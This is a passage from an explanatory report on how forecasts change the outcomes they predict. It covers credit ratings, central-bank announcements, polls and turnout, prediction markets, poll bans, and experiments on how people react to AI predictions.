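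Option theory may have contributed to the 1987 crash that discredited the formula. That would be a case of what MacKenzie later called "counterperformativity", where using a model makes the world less like the model. Many large funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from the theory, which required them to sell more as the market fell, and they sold heavily on the day of the crash. But Richard Roll noted in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) that markets fell around the world, including in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. The evidence that traders moved prices towards the formula in the 1970s is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that portfolio insurance caused the formula's failure in 1987.

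### Credit ratings

Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate companies and governments by how likely they are to default on their debts. These ratings can bring about what they predict, because they affect the interest that lenders charge. Suppose a company earns $8 million a year before interest and must renew $100 million of debt. If an agency rates it as safe, lenders charge 5 per cent, and the company can easily pay the $5 million a year. If the agency rates it as risky, lenders charge 9 per cent, and the company can't pay the $9 million a year out of its earnings.

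In Gustavo Manso's model (*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, 2013), even a rating agency that cares only about accuracy may have to cut a borrower's rating by several grades after slightly bad news, because each cut makes default more likely. Manso argues that agencies should also consider how their ratings affect a borrower's chance of survival.

This effect is hard to measure because agencies usually downgrade companies that are already in trouble. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) therefore examines company downgrades that follow a downgrade of the company's government. Agencies have generally avoided rating a company above its own government, so when they downgrade a government, they tend to downgrade companies that had the same rating or a higher one, even if nothing has changed in those businesses. The paper compares these companies with similar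 ones whose ratings were already below the government's.

Both groups faced the same national crisis, but the companies at the ceiling suffered larger downgrades. Their borrowing costs rose, and they borrowed and invested less than the comparison companies. The comparison would be misleading if a government in trouble was especially likely to tax its strongest companies, because lenders would then have another reason to worry about them. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a rating can harm a company. The study measured effects on borrowing and investment, so it doesn't show whether the downgrades eventually caused defaults.

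A rating can affect a company even if nobody believes it, because regulations limit which bonds many institutions may hold. In 2003 American regulators approved a fourth agency, DBRS, for use under such rules. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan, 2010) found that companies' borrowing costs then moved in the direction implied by their DBRS ratings. Costs fell by 0.39 percentage points for each grade by which a company's DBRS rating exceeded its ratings from other agencies. Investors could read DBRS's ratings before the approval, so the change must have come largely from the rules.

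### Giving people a professional forecast

A forecast of recession could fulfil itself if it led households to spend less and firms to cancel investments. Economists can test the early steps of this process by showing forecasts to randomly chosen people.

Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart, in *How Do Expectations about the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (2020), ran such an experiment with a representative sample of Americans. Each person saw one of two real professional forecasts, which put the chance of a recession at either 5 or 35 per cent. People who saw the higher figure became more pessimistic about the economy and their own finances, and they adjusted their spending plans and share purchases. Those whose jobs were most exposed to a recession became more worried about unemployment.

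Disagreement among forecasters can affect behaviour, as can their average forecast. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending* (2024), Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues gave European households different information about professional growth forecasts, including how far apart the forecasts were. Households that became more uncertain about growth spent less in the following months. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions* (2023), Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion did a similar experiment with firms in New Zealand. Six months later, managers whose uncertainty had increased had cut employment, investment and prices compared with the others.

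An inflation forecast can fulfil itself most directly if firms raise their prices because they expect other prices to rise. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele found some evidence of this among Italian firms in *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (2020). A regular survey gave randomly selected firms the latest inflation rate, and those that came to expect higher inflation raised their prices somewhat more. However, the firms saw recent inflation, not a forecast, so this measures only the effect of the expectation.

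These effects may also be short-lived. In *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber gave almost 20,000 Americans various facts about inflation and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. People who read the Federal Reserve's statement or forecast changed their expectations considerably, but the effect mostly wore off within six months. Reading a newspaper report of the Federal Reserve's meeting had about half as much effect as reading the statement from that meeting, and most people hear about central banks only through the news.

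These experiments show that professional forecasts change what people believe and do, but they reach too few people to affect the whole economy, so none shows that a forecast has caused a recession. If every household saw a gloomy forecast and cut its spending, shops would earn less and dismiss staff, which could make the forecast come true. But the central bank would see the forecast too and could cut interest rates to try to prevent a recession. The experiments don't show which of these reactions would be stronger.

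### Central-bank forecasts

A central bank can change the outcomes it forecasts. If its staff expect 4 per cent inflation, it can raise interest rates to bring inflation down to 2 per cent. Federal Reserve officials read their staff's forecasts before setting interest rates, so these are not sealed forecasts in the sense used earlier, even though the Federal Reserve keeps them from the public for about five years.

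The public can also try to infer the forecast from the decision. Patomäki (2019), in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, observes that announcing a change of policy can act as a prediction that alters events. An unexpected rise in interest rates should make people expect slower growth, since borrowing becomes more expensive. But if they think the central bank raised rates because it saw signs of a boom, they may expect faster growth.

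Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found evidence for this second reaction in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018). They measured how far interest rates moved in the half-hour around each Federal Reserve announcement, to exclude the effects of other news. When rates rose unexpectedly, professional forecasters raised their growth predictions that month. Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that the announcements had revealed the Federal Reserve's optimism about growth.

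Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson dispute this in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023). Suppose forecasters answer a survey at the start of the month, and a week later the government reports unexpectedly strong employment. The Federal Reserve then raises rates more than investors expected, and in the next survey the forecasters predict faster growth. The employment report could explain both the rate increase and the new forecasts, even if nobody learned anything from the Federal Reserve. The half-hour window doesn't prevent this problem, because the surveys are a month apart.

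When Bauer and Swanson allowed for economic news released before each announcement, the puzzling reaction largely disappeared. They also asked the forecasters, and few reported raising their growth predictions after an unexpected rate rise. This is strong evidence against a large effect on average, though forecasters may misremember how they revise their predictions. Some announcements may still reveal information. Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi, in *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises* (2020), looked at cases in which share prices and interest rates rose together within minutes of an announcement. Higher rates alone should push shares down, so investors may have concluded that the bank had good news about the economy.

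### An AI scenario and a fall in share prices

American share prices fell sharply in February 2026 after Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay about AI. The essay is dated Sunday 22 February but is written as a memo from June 2028. In its story, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies that lose sales buy more AI and dismiss more people. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its peak. Citrini Research called this "a scenario, not a prediction".

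The Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points on the Monday, and many people blamed the essay. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports share-price falls of more than 9 per cent at the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, and of 13 per cent at IBM.

IBM's fall has a more obvious explanation. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) linked it to a blog post that the AI company Anthropic published that Monday. Anthropic claimed that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language. Many banks and governments run such programs on IBM machines. IBM is one of the 30 companies in the Dow, so its fall accounts for part of the Dow's 800-point fall.

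Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thinks the essay may have contributed to that day's fall, but he also mentions new American tariffs and the risk of an attack on Iran. Investors already feared AI before the essay appeared. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reports that the S&P 500 fell by 1.6 per cent on 12 February, ten days before the essay, as investors sold companies that AI might harm. The Dow's 800-point fall after the essay was about the same size in percentage terms.

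Economists often try to isolate the effect of news with an event study. They estimate how a share would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and attribute any difference to the news. But the essay came out at a weekend, when American exchanges were closed, so Monday's opening prices reflected everything that had happened since Friday. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study of AI news from early that year, left 23 February out of its main results because that date overlapped with another event the next day. Around that second event, the study found that trading roughly doubled among both the service vendors and the control companies.

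A better choice of dates would not have fully solved the problem. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that such studies can misstate the effect of news if they wrongly estimate how prices would normally have moved, as they almost always do. The error is worst in volatile periods and when the timing of the news is related to market conditions. Both conditions apply here, since an essay about AI destroying jobs was more likely to go viral when investors were already selling software shares.

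Krugman points out that the essay contained opinion and no new facts. If it did move prices, investors may have found its argument convincing, or they may have sold because they expected other readers to sell, like depositors who join a run on a bank they know to be sound. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* notes that forecasts of short-term earnings growth for American software companies rose throughout February as their shares fell. Investors were therefore probably not reacting to worse results in the near future, though they may have become more worried about later years.

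The fall in share prices is also weak evidence of whether the scenario will come true. It meant that investors would pay less for shares, while the scenario concerns unemployment and a much larger crash over the following two years. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current economic data, according to Fortune (2026).

The scenario could help to fulfil itself in one way. In the story, falling share prices lead company boards to dismiss staff and spend the savings on AI. If real boards responded to February's losses in the same way, the essay could have made the job losses it described slightly more likely. Researchers could check whether companies whose shares fell sharply that week later cut more jobs than similar companies whose shares held up.

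## Do polls and election forecasts change elections?

Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster who knew how voters would react to a forecast could still publish a correct one. He did not show how much real voters react. Their reactions are harder to measure than those of investors, because a share has a new price every minute, while an electorate votes once, in secret, after months of polls, advertisements and news.

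A forecast can affect the result by several routes, which push in different directions.

| Route | Possible reaction | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | The leader's supporters think the race is won and stay at home | Self-defeating |
| Turnout | The trailing candidate's supporters think it is lost and stay at home | Self-fulfilling |
| Switching | Voters join the leader (bandwagon effect) | Self-fulfilling |
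| Switching | Voters move to the candidate who is behind (underdog effect) | Self-defeating |
| Tactical voting | Voters leave a favourite with no chance for an acceptable candidate who has one | Self-fulfilling for the hopeless candidates, either way for the leader |
| Donors, parties and press | They give money and attention to candidates who look likely to win | Self-fulfilling |

A forecast can change what thousands of people do and barely affect the result, because its effects can offset each other. Suppose a candidate would win by 520,000 votes to 480,000 if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of this lead persuades 1 per cent of the other side's voters to switch, which widens the gap by 9,600 votes. It also persuades 2 per cent of the leader's supporters not to vote, which narrows the gap by 10,400. About 15,000 people have changed their behaviour, but the lead has shrunk by only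 800 votes.

### How people read a win probability

Many forecasters now combine polls to estimate a candidate's probability of winning, not just the expected share of the vote. A small lead in votes can produce a very high probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the candidate has about an 87 per cent chance of winning. Halving the standard deviation raises that chance to about 99 per cent. Forecasters can easily underestimate the uncertainty by this much, because the true error of election polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report.

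In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) described an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 Americans and gave them an expected vote share, the matching win probability, or both. People who read that their preferred candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote expected 56.5 per cent on average. Those who read that the candidate had an 87 per cent chance of winning expected 64.6 per cent of the vote, which would be a landslide. Some had confused the two numbers, since 8.6 per cent of those who saw only a win probability gave a vote share within one point of it.

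About 93 per cent of people in every group said they would vote, but saying so takes no effort. Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, a game in which 1,171 participants had to pay to vote. Each started with $15 and joined a team in each of five rounds. A vote cost $1 and made the team more likely to win. Members gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a win probability, both drawn at random.

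About 3.4 percentage points fewer participants voted when the win probability was 20 points away from even, and 6.9 points fewer voted when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect, but people may still respond to it. The shares in the game were never more than 10 points from even, and their estimated effect per point was nearly as large as that of the probabilities, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Win probabilities may discourage voting mainly because they express a modest lead as a much bigger number.

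The participants did not calculate carefully. A deciding vote would turn a $2 loss into a $2 gain, so paying $1 to vote made sense only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25 per cent. In a follow-up, participants voted about as often whether they believed the group had about 32 members or about 512. They seem to have roughly judged whether the race was still open.

They also voted less when the forecast was lopsided in either direction, and Westwood and colleagues found no sign that it mattered which team was ahead. The game is evidence that confident forecasts lower turnout, but not that they hurt the leader, because the same candidate wins if both sides lose voters at the same rate.

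### Turnout in real elections

France provides the clearest case of people voting after they could have seen an estimate of the result. Until 2005 the whole country voted on a Sunday, and at 8 p.m. Paris time television channels announced estimates of the presidential result that were usually within 0.3 points for each candidate. Polls were still open in French Polynesia, where it was morning, and in the French Caribbean, where it was early afternoon. These western territories have about 1.5 per cent of the electorate, so their votes could hardly ever change the result. From 2005 they voted on the Saturday instead.

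*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares the western territories with the eastern ones, which had always voted before the announcement. Between the 2002 and 2007 presidential elections, average turnout rose from 46 to 65 per cent in the west and from 55 to 64 per cent in the east. The paper estimates that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Its other estimates, which use more elections or different adjustments, range from 6 to 18 points.

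Something else might have changed in the western territories in those years. To check, Morton and colleagues looked at parliamentary elections, in which each territory chooses its own members, so the mainland result doesn't settle the local race. Turnout in these elections did not rise significantly more in the west than in the east. This is reassuring, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of 11 points. Stronger support comes from presidential elections, in which turnout jumped in every western territory after the reform.

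The French voters had learned the result, which is much more discouraging than a forecast that might be wrong. Leaked exit polls are a milder case. In the 2017 presidential run-off, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before French polling stations had closed. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different times of day with the first round and with earlier elections, and finds that turnout fell by around 3 to 4 points after the polls were published.

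Ordinary polls, published days before a vote, have smaller effects. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, used records from Geneva, where about 90 per cent of voters vote by post and officials count the envelopes that arrive each day. The last national poll before a Swiss referendum usually comes out 11 days before the vote, so the researchers could compare turnout in the same referendum just before and just after the poll.

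A study of 52 referendums found that closer polls raised turnout. The average poll showed one side ahead by 61 to 39, and a poll one standard deviation closer showed about 55 to 45. The closer poll raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. Turnout was still higher on the day of the referendum, so people had not merely posted their ballots sooner. Before the polls came out, turnout had been no different for the questions that would prove close.

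Campaigners' response to close polls does not seem to explain the extra votes. Turnout rose from the first day after a close poll, but political advertising in newspapers (Swiss law bans it on television and radio) did not increase until three days after. Bursztyn and colleagues also found that close polls raised turnout more in cantons whose newspapers gave them more coverage, which supports the view that voters were reacting to the polls themselves.

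American field experiments have mostly found that polls have little or no effect on turnout. Before the 2010 elections for state governor, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed voters different polls, some suggesting a close race and others a comfortable lead (*One in a Million*, 2020). The polls changed how close voters thought the race was, but not their decisions about whether to vote. A much larger randomised trial in 2014 also found little relationship between which polls people saw and whether they voted.

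American experiments have produced mixed results. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, telephoned voters in seven states. They told some that contests of a certain kind had been decided by few votes, and others that they had been decided by many. The message about narrow margins raised turnout more than a standard reminder to vote did.

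These results can be reconciled. A French voter in Polynesia moved from doubt to near certainty, about the largest change in belief a forecast could cause. In the American experiments, people who received no poll from the researchers could read one in the newspaper the next morning. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that by election day they may have held much the same beliefs as the people who were sent a poll. If so, comparing the two groups' turnout would not measure the effect of beliefs. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of their evidence depends on how much they changed people's beliefs.

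How people receive the information may also matter. Some of the experiments that found no effect used postcards, which people can throw away unread, while a telephone caller knows that somebody answered. A national poll also reaches everyone at once, so people discuss it and may urge each other to vote. Swiss voters already have the ballot at home and can respond to a poll the same evening by walking to the postbox. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The studies suggest that near certainty about the result lowers turnout considerably, while an ordinary poll changes it by about a percentage point at most.

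### Bandwagons and underdogs

Survey experiments often find that voters move towards whoever is doing well. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found that people who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it. It also found some evidence that a falling party lost support, and none that it attracted sympathy. But participants in such experiments have just read a poll and have little else to go on, so the effect on a real vote weeks later is probably smaller.

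The French reform offers a test with real votes. Before 2005, when voters in the western territories knew the winner before they voted, a bigger lead for a candidate on the mainland went with a bigger lead for the same candidate in those territories. After the reform, the relationship reversed. Morton and colleagues interpret this as a bandwagon effect. The evidence is much weaker than for their result on turnout, because the trend after the reform is estimated from only four results, the two rounds of two presidential elections. The data also can't show whether people switched to the winner or the loser's supporters stayed at home.

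Marc Meredith and Neil Malhotra studied the 2008 presidential primary in California, where some small precincts had to vote by post. Candidates who had withdrawn before election day did better in those precincts, and Barack Obama, then the front-runner, did worse. Early voters had missed the latest news, so this is evidence that late information changes votes. It is less clear that Obama's lead was the information that mattered.

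The Swiss referendums suggest the opposite. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated support for the trailing side in each of 2,176 municipalities from local votes for the parties that backed that side. After a close poll, turnout rose more where this estimated support was higher, and the trailing side did better there. They call this an underdog effect, though it refers to changes in who votes rather than to voters switching sides.

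After a close poll, a municipality with 20 points more estimated support for the trailing side than another gave that side about 9 points more of the vote. Nearly 8 of those points would have appeared after an average poll too, because people tend to vote as their party recommends. Only about 1.3 points are associated with the closeness of the poll, and even that may not be wholly due to the poll, since close referendums may be the ones on which party supporters divide most sharply.

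Bursztyn and colleagues simulated 57 referendums to test whether such effects could change a result. If every close poll had shown an average lead instead, three results would have been different, including two votes on immigration. If every poll had been one standard deviation closer, four others would have changed. These numbers depend on a strong assumption, that the national response can be inferred from differences between municipalities in the same canton. Those differences show which municipalities responded more, but not how much the country as a whole did. The safest conclusion is that polls can decide a very close vote but almost never a lopsided one. Whether they help the leader or the challenger seems to vary with the setting.

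### An accidental experiment in Peru

When more than two candidates are running, voters may also use polls to avoid wasting a vote. Peru held the first round of its presidential election on Sunday 12 April 2026, with the top two candidates to go on to a run-off. Ballot materials failed to reach 13 voting centres in Lima, so the 55,261 electors registered there had to vote on the Monday. By then, two polling firms had published estimates of the result. Both put Keiko Fujimori first, but they disagreed about who was second.

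*Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) compared these centres with similar ones in the same part of Lima that had voted on time. The last column of the table shows the difference in each candidate's vote on the Monday, in percentage points of the registered electorate.

| Candidate | Datum estimate (%) | Ipsos estimate (%) | Difference among Monday voters |
|---|---|---|---|
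| Fujimori | 16.5 | 16.6 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| López Aliaga | 12.8 | 11.0 | +3.9 |
| Nieto | 11.6 | 10.7 | +11.2 |
| Belmont | 10.5 | 11.8 | −2.8 |
| Sánchez | 10.0 | 12.1 | +1.2 |
| López Chau | 8.6 | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| Álvarez | 7.1 | 7.0 | −4.4 |
| Others | 22.9 | 23.7 | −9.9 |

This looks like tactical voting, not a bandwagon. The leader gained almost nothing, while candidates with little chance of reaching the run-off lost many votes to those who still had a chance. Jorge Nieto, a centrist, gained most, perhaps because the estimates suggested that two right-wing candidates might otherwise face each other. Ricardo Belmont lost votes despite being close to second place, but there had been news reports about his health and his absence from his own polling station.

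Besides having different information, the Monday voters had to come back on a working day, and abstention was 5.8 points higher at the delayed centres. If Nieto's supporters were more willing to return than other people, his share would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. The same parties also gained and lost in the elections for Congress held on the same ballot, though by less. Gallardo and colleagues suggest that voters wanted the president and Congress to be from the same party, or were reacting to estimates for Congress that Ipsos had also published. A different mix of voters could produce the same pattern, but it seems unlikely that this alone could explain a gain as large as Nieto's.

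His 11.2 points amounted to about 6,200 votes, which did not get him into the run-off. Roberto Sánchez advanced instead. If the whole country had voted after seeing those estimates, the contest for second place could easily have ended differently.

### Donors, parties and the press

A poll may matter more if it changes the behaviour of a few people with money or power. The Swiss study provides some of the best evidence, because it found that campaigners bought more newspaper advertising after a poll showed a close race. This extra spending can help either side.

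Polls could help the leading candidate by influencing donors, who may not want to back a lost cause. A trailing candidate who can't pay for staff and advertisements then falls further behind. This is plausible but difficult to show, because a bad debate or scandal that lowers a candidate's poll numbers may also put off donors directly. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need polls that changed for reasons unrelated to the candidate, such as an unusually poor result caused only by sampling error, and would check whether donations fell afterwards.

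### Did confident forecasts cost Clinton the 2016 election?

Most forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of beating Donald Trump. After she lost, she recalled people apologising to her for not voting because they "didn't think you needed me". She lost Michigan by 0.2 per cent of the vote, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and would have become president if she had won all three.

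Westwood and colleagues give several reasons to take the claim seriously. The websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences, so Democrats were more likely to see the forecasts. In the first experiment, a win probability increased people's certainty most when their candidate was ahead. If Clinton's supporters alone had responded as strongly as participants in the voting game, she would have lost far more votes than she needed to win those three states.

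But in the game, supporters of the trailing team stayed at home just as often. The participants also saw a forecast just before each decision, and it was the main thing they knew about the contest. A national survey gives a more realistic idea of the possible effect. More than 30 per cent of Democrats in 2016 expected Clinton to win comfortably. Across elections since 1952, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to vote than those who expected a close race.

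If overconfidence caused all of that difference, it would have lowered turnout among Democrats by about 0.75 percentage points (30 per cent of 2.5). If 70 per cent of Democrats usually vote and they cast half of all votes, the lost votes would be about half a per cent of the total, enough to change the result in Michigan but not in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

This rough figure favours the claim in two ways. It attributes all the Democrats' confidence to forecasts, though some must have come from ordinary polls and friends, and it assumes that no Trump supporter stayed at home in despair. But the effect may have been larger in some states than in others. Changes in turnout alone were probably not enough to decide the election, though nobody can rule it out. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* says that the research could not settle whether the forecasts were decisive.

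Forecasts may also have influenced a few powerful people. Eleven days before the election, the director of the FBI, James Comey, told Congress that he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later said that his certainty she would win had affected his decision. The Obama administration's confidence in her victory was reportedly one reason for its muted response to Russian interference. Either decision could have moved more votes than overconfidence among her supporters did. But Comey and the administration could have formed the same view from ordinary polls, which also had Clinton ahead, so we can't tell what the win probabilities added.

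### Prediction markets since 2024

On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. People read a price of 60 cents as a 60 per cent chance. *Price as Focal Point* argues that such prices can coordinate donors, journalists and party leaders, because each knows the others have seen the same number. Its main example is Joe Biden's debate with Trump in June 2024. The market's estimate of the chance that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19 per cent before the debate to about 50 per cent the next day, and he withdrew in July.

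But the donors and party leaders had also watched the debate, and might have abandoned Biden just as quickly without a market. The paper acknowledges that the size of the effect is unknown. It proposes an index to predict which price changes will influence people, on the theory that lasting changes matter more than brief ones. Trump's price rose by 11 cents after the debate but was only 2 cents up four hours later. It also rose by 11 cents after the attempt to assassinate him in July, and stayed there. The index is still a hypothesis, because some of its inputs are rough judgements and the paper does not compare its scores with donations or news coverage.

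An error in 2018 comes closer to testing whether one forecast can move a market. On the night of that year's congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's model misread partial results and briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the price of a bet on the Republicans keeping the House rose above 50 cents on the market PredictIt, and that the interest rate on American government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The traders may have been copying the model, but they could see the same partial results and may have misread them on their own.

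Unlike polls, markets also give people a financial motive to influence the election. If a trader holds a million contracts that each pay $1 if a candidate wins, every percentage point added to that candidate's chance of winning raises the trader's expected payout by $10,000. The trader may then profit from paying for advertisements or spreading a damaging story about the opponent. PredictIt long limited each trader to $850 on any one outcome. At 40 cents each, that buys 2,125 contracts, and an extra percentage point adds about $21 to the expected payout.

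Someone who wants a candidate to look strong may also buy contracts to raise the price, and treat any loss as the cost of publicity. This is cheapest when a market has few traders. In the early months of Polymarket's 2024 presidential market, an order of a given size moved the price more than ten times as far as it did near the election. *Price as Focal Point* notes that journalists were citing the market heavily by the summer, before its price had become hard to move.

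The most visible prediction platform in the 2024 election cycle was less accurate than PredictIt. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined more than 2,500 markets from that cycle and found that 93 per cent of those on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 per cent on Kalshi and 67 per cent on Polymarket. PredictIt's limit on stakes may have improved its accuracy, but the platforms differ in many other ways.

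All this is reason to worry about motives, but none of the studies described here shows a trader changing the result of an election. None measures the effect of market prices on the American midterm elections of November 2026 either. Researchers could use those elections to test whether prices influence donors, by comparing donations after price changes that followed real news with donations after changes caused by a single large order. If donors reacted to the large orders too, the price itself must have influenced them.

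### Bans on publishing polls

Many countries restrict the publication of polls before or during a vote. Italy bans new polls in the last 15 days, Switzerland in the last 10, and France on election day and the day before. The United States and Australia have no such rule. Restrictions on exit polls are more common. Morton and colleagues cite a survey of 66 countries, of which 59 allowed exit polls, but 41 of those banned publishing the results before voting ended.

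The evidence supports the rules on exit polls better than the longer bans. Late in the day, an exit poll can leave little doubt about the winner, and the French studies suggest this keeps many people at home. An exit poll also gives early voters more influence than late voters. But the rules are hard to enforce. French voters can read Belgian and Swiss websites, and in 2007 so many did that several of the sites crashed. The 2005 reform worked better because it changed when people voted, so there was no result to leak.

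No study described here measures how a ban on pre-election polls affects a result. The nearest substitute is the Swiss simulation, which replaces every close poll with an average one. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to having no poll if voters without one would assume an average lead, but voters might assume something else. Voters would also remember polls published before the ban. If a candidate's support collapses in the final week, tactical voters may stick with someone who no longer has a chance, while parties that can afford private polls would know about the collapse.

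Peru had such a ban in 2026, which stopped its media from publishing polls from 6 April until the election. Sunday's voters therefore had to choose between half a dozen plausible challengers using polls that were nearly a week old. The ban may also have made Sunday evening's estimates more influential, because they were the first new figures most Monday voters had seen in a week.

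## How do people act on predictions made by AI systems?

By late 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting world events about as well as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters won by about 20 points. In the summer of 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). However, they beat a team of all 274 AI systems by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system.

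The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July. (Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores on ForecastBench date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but not of the Metaculus result, where people and AI systems competed in the same season. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, and that by August none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. An AI system can therefore do well on those questions by repeating what traders already think.

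de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition against people. But tournament scores don't show how people respond to an AI's forecast, since few people act on tournament answers.

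### Newcomb's problem with an AI predictor

People can also react to a prediction without knowing what it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. A participant may take both boxes or only Box B.

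An AI has supposedly predicted the participant's choice before they make it. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Participants don't know the prediction, but they know that the contents of Box B are already fixed.

In causal reasoning, taking both boxes is better because it always pays a dollar more: $4 instead of $3 if Box B is full, and $1 instead of nothing if it is empty. Evidential reasoning treats the choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability p whichever choice a person makes, taking only Box B pays 3p dollars on average, and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − p). Taking only Box B therefore looks better if p is above two-thirds. In the usual philosophical version, Box A contains $1,000 and Box B may contain $1 million, so taking only Box B would look better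 even if the predictor were barely better than chance.

The table shows how many people took only Box B, giving up the certain dollar. In Study 3, participants made equivalent choices in imaginary situations, with no money at stake.

| Study | What decided the reward | Gave up the certain reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 1 | AI | 41.0% |
| 2 (601 people) | Random generator | 15.3% |
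| 2 | AI, without a conversation | 45.0% |
| 2 | AI, after a conversation | 42.0% |
| 3 (303 people) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| 3 | Human expert's prediction | 36.6% |
| 3 | AI prediction | 26.7% |

The AI did not really predict anything. In Study 2, some participants first talked to a chatbot that asked about their attitudes to risk and luck, then claimed to know what they would do. The conversation made no significant difference, so the label "AI" seems to have been enough.

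Across the first two studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI as with a random device. Naito and Shirado say more than 40 per cent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. This overstates the AI's effect, because 15 to 26 per cent gave up the dollar even when a random device filled the box, which neither kind of reasoning supports. The AI raised that share by about 15 percentage points in Study 1 and 27 to 30 in Study 2.

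The researchers' explanation is that the AI moved people towards evidential reasoning. Participants in Study 2 expected the AI to be right about 62 per cent of the time, although they had no information about its accuracy. But evidential reasoning favours taking only Box B when the AI's expected accuracy is above two-thirds. At 62 per cent, it favours taking both boxes, which has an expected payoff of $2.14 rather than $1.86. People who took only Box B also had much the same beliefs about the AI's accuracy as people who took both.

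Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they connected their final choice with the one they had expected to make. The researchers inferred this connection from the choices and did not measure it separately. Some participants may have misunderstood the game, despite passing a comprehension check. A few said that the AI would expect them to be cautious, so they did the opposite and took only Box B, which would have been empty if they were right about the AI.

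In one of Study 3's situations, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether they will go to interviews elsewhere. The participant must then choose whether to accept another interview. One participant declined it to avoid jeopardising the offer, which suggests they doubted that the decision was really final, a reasonable doubt to have about a real employer. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than those by AI in this study, so the effect is not limited to AI.

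#### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted that they would take only Box B for 100 of them, and both boxes for the other 101. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 per cent in the first round to 59.2 per cent in the last, although it never changed its predictions.

When the AI always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, so participants who took only that box got nothing. As the game went on, more participants took both boxes, until only 30.6 per cent still gave up the dollar by taking only Box B. When the AI always predicted "only Box B", that share stayed at about half.

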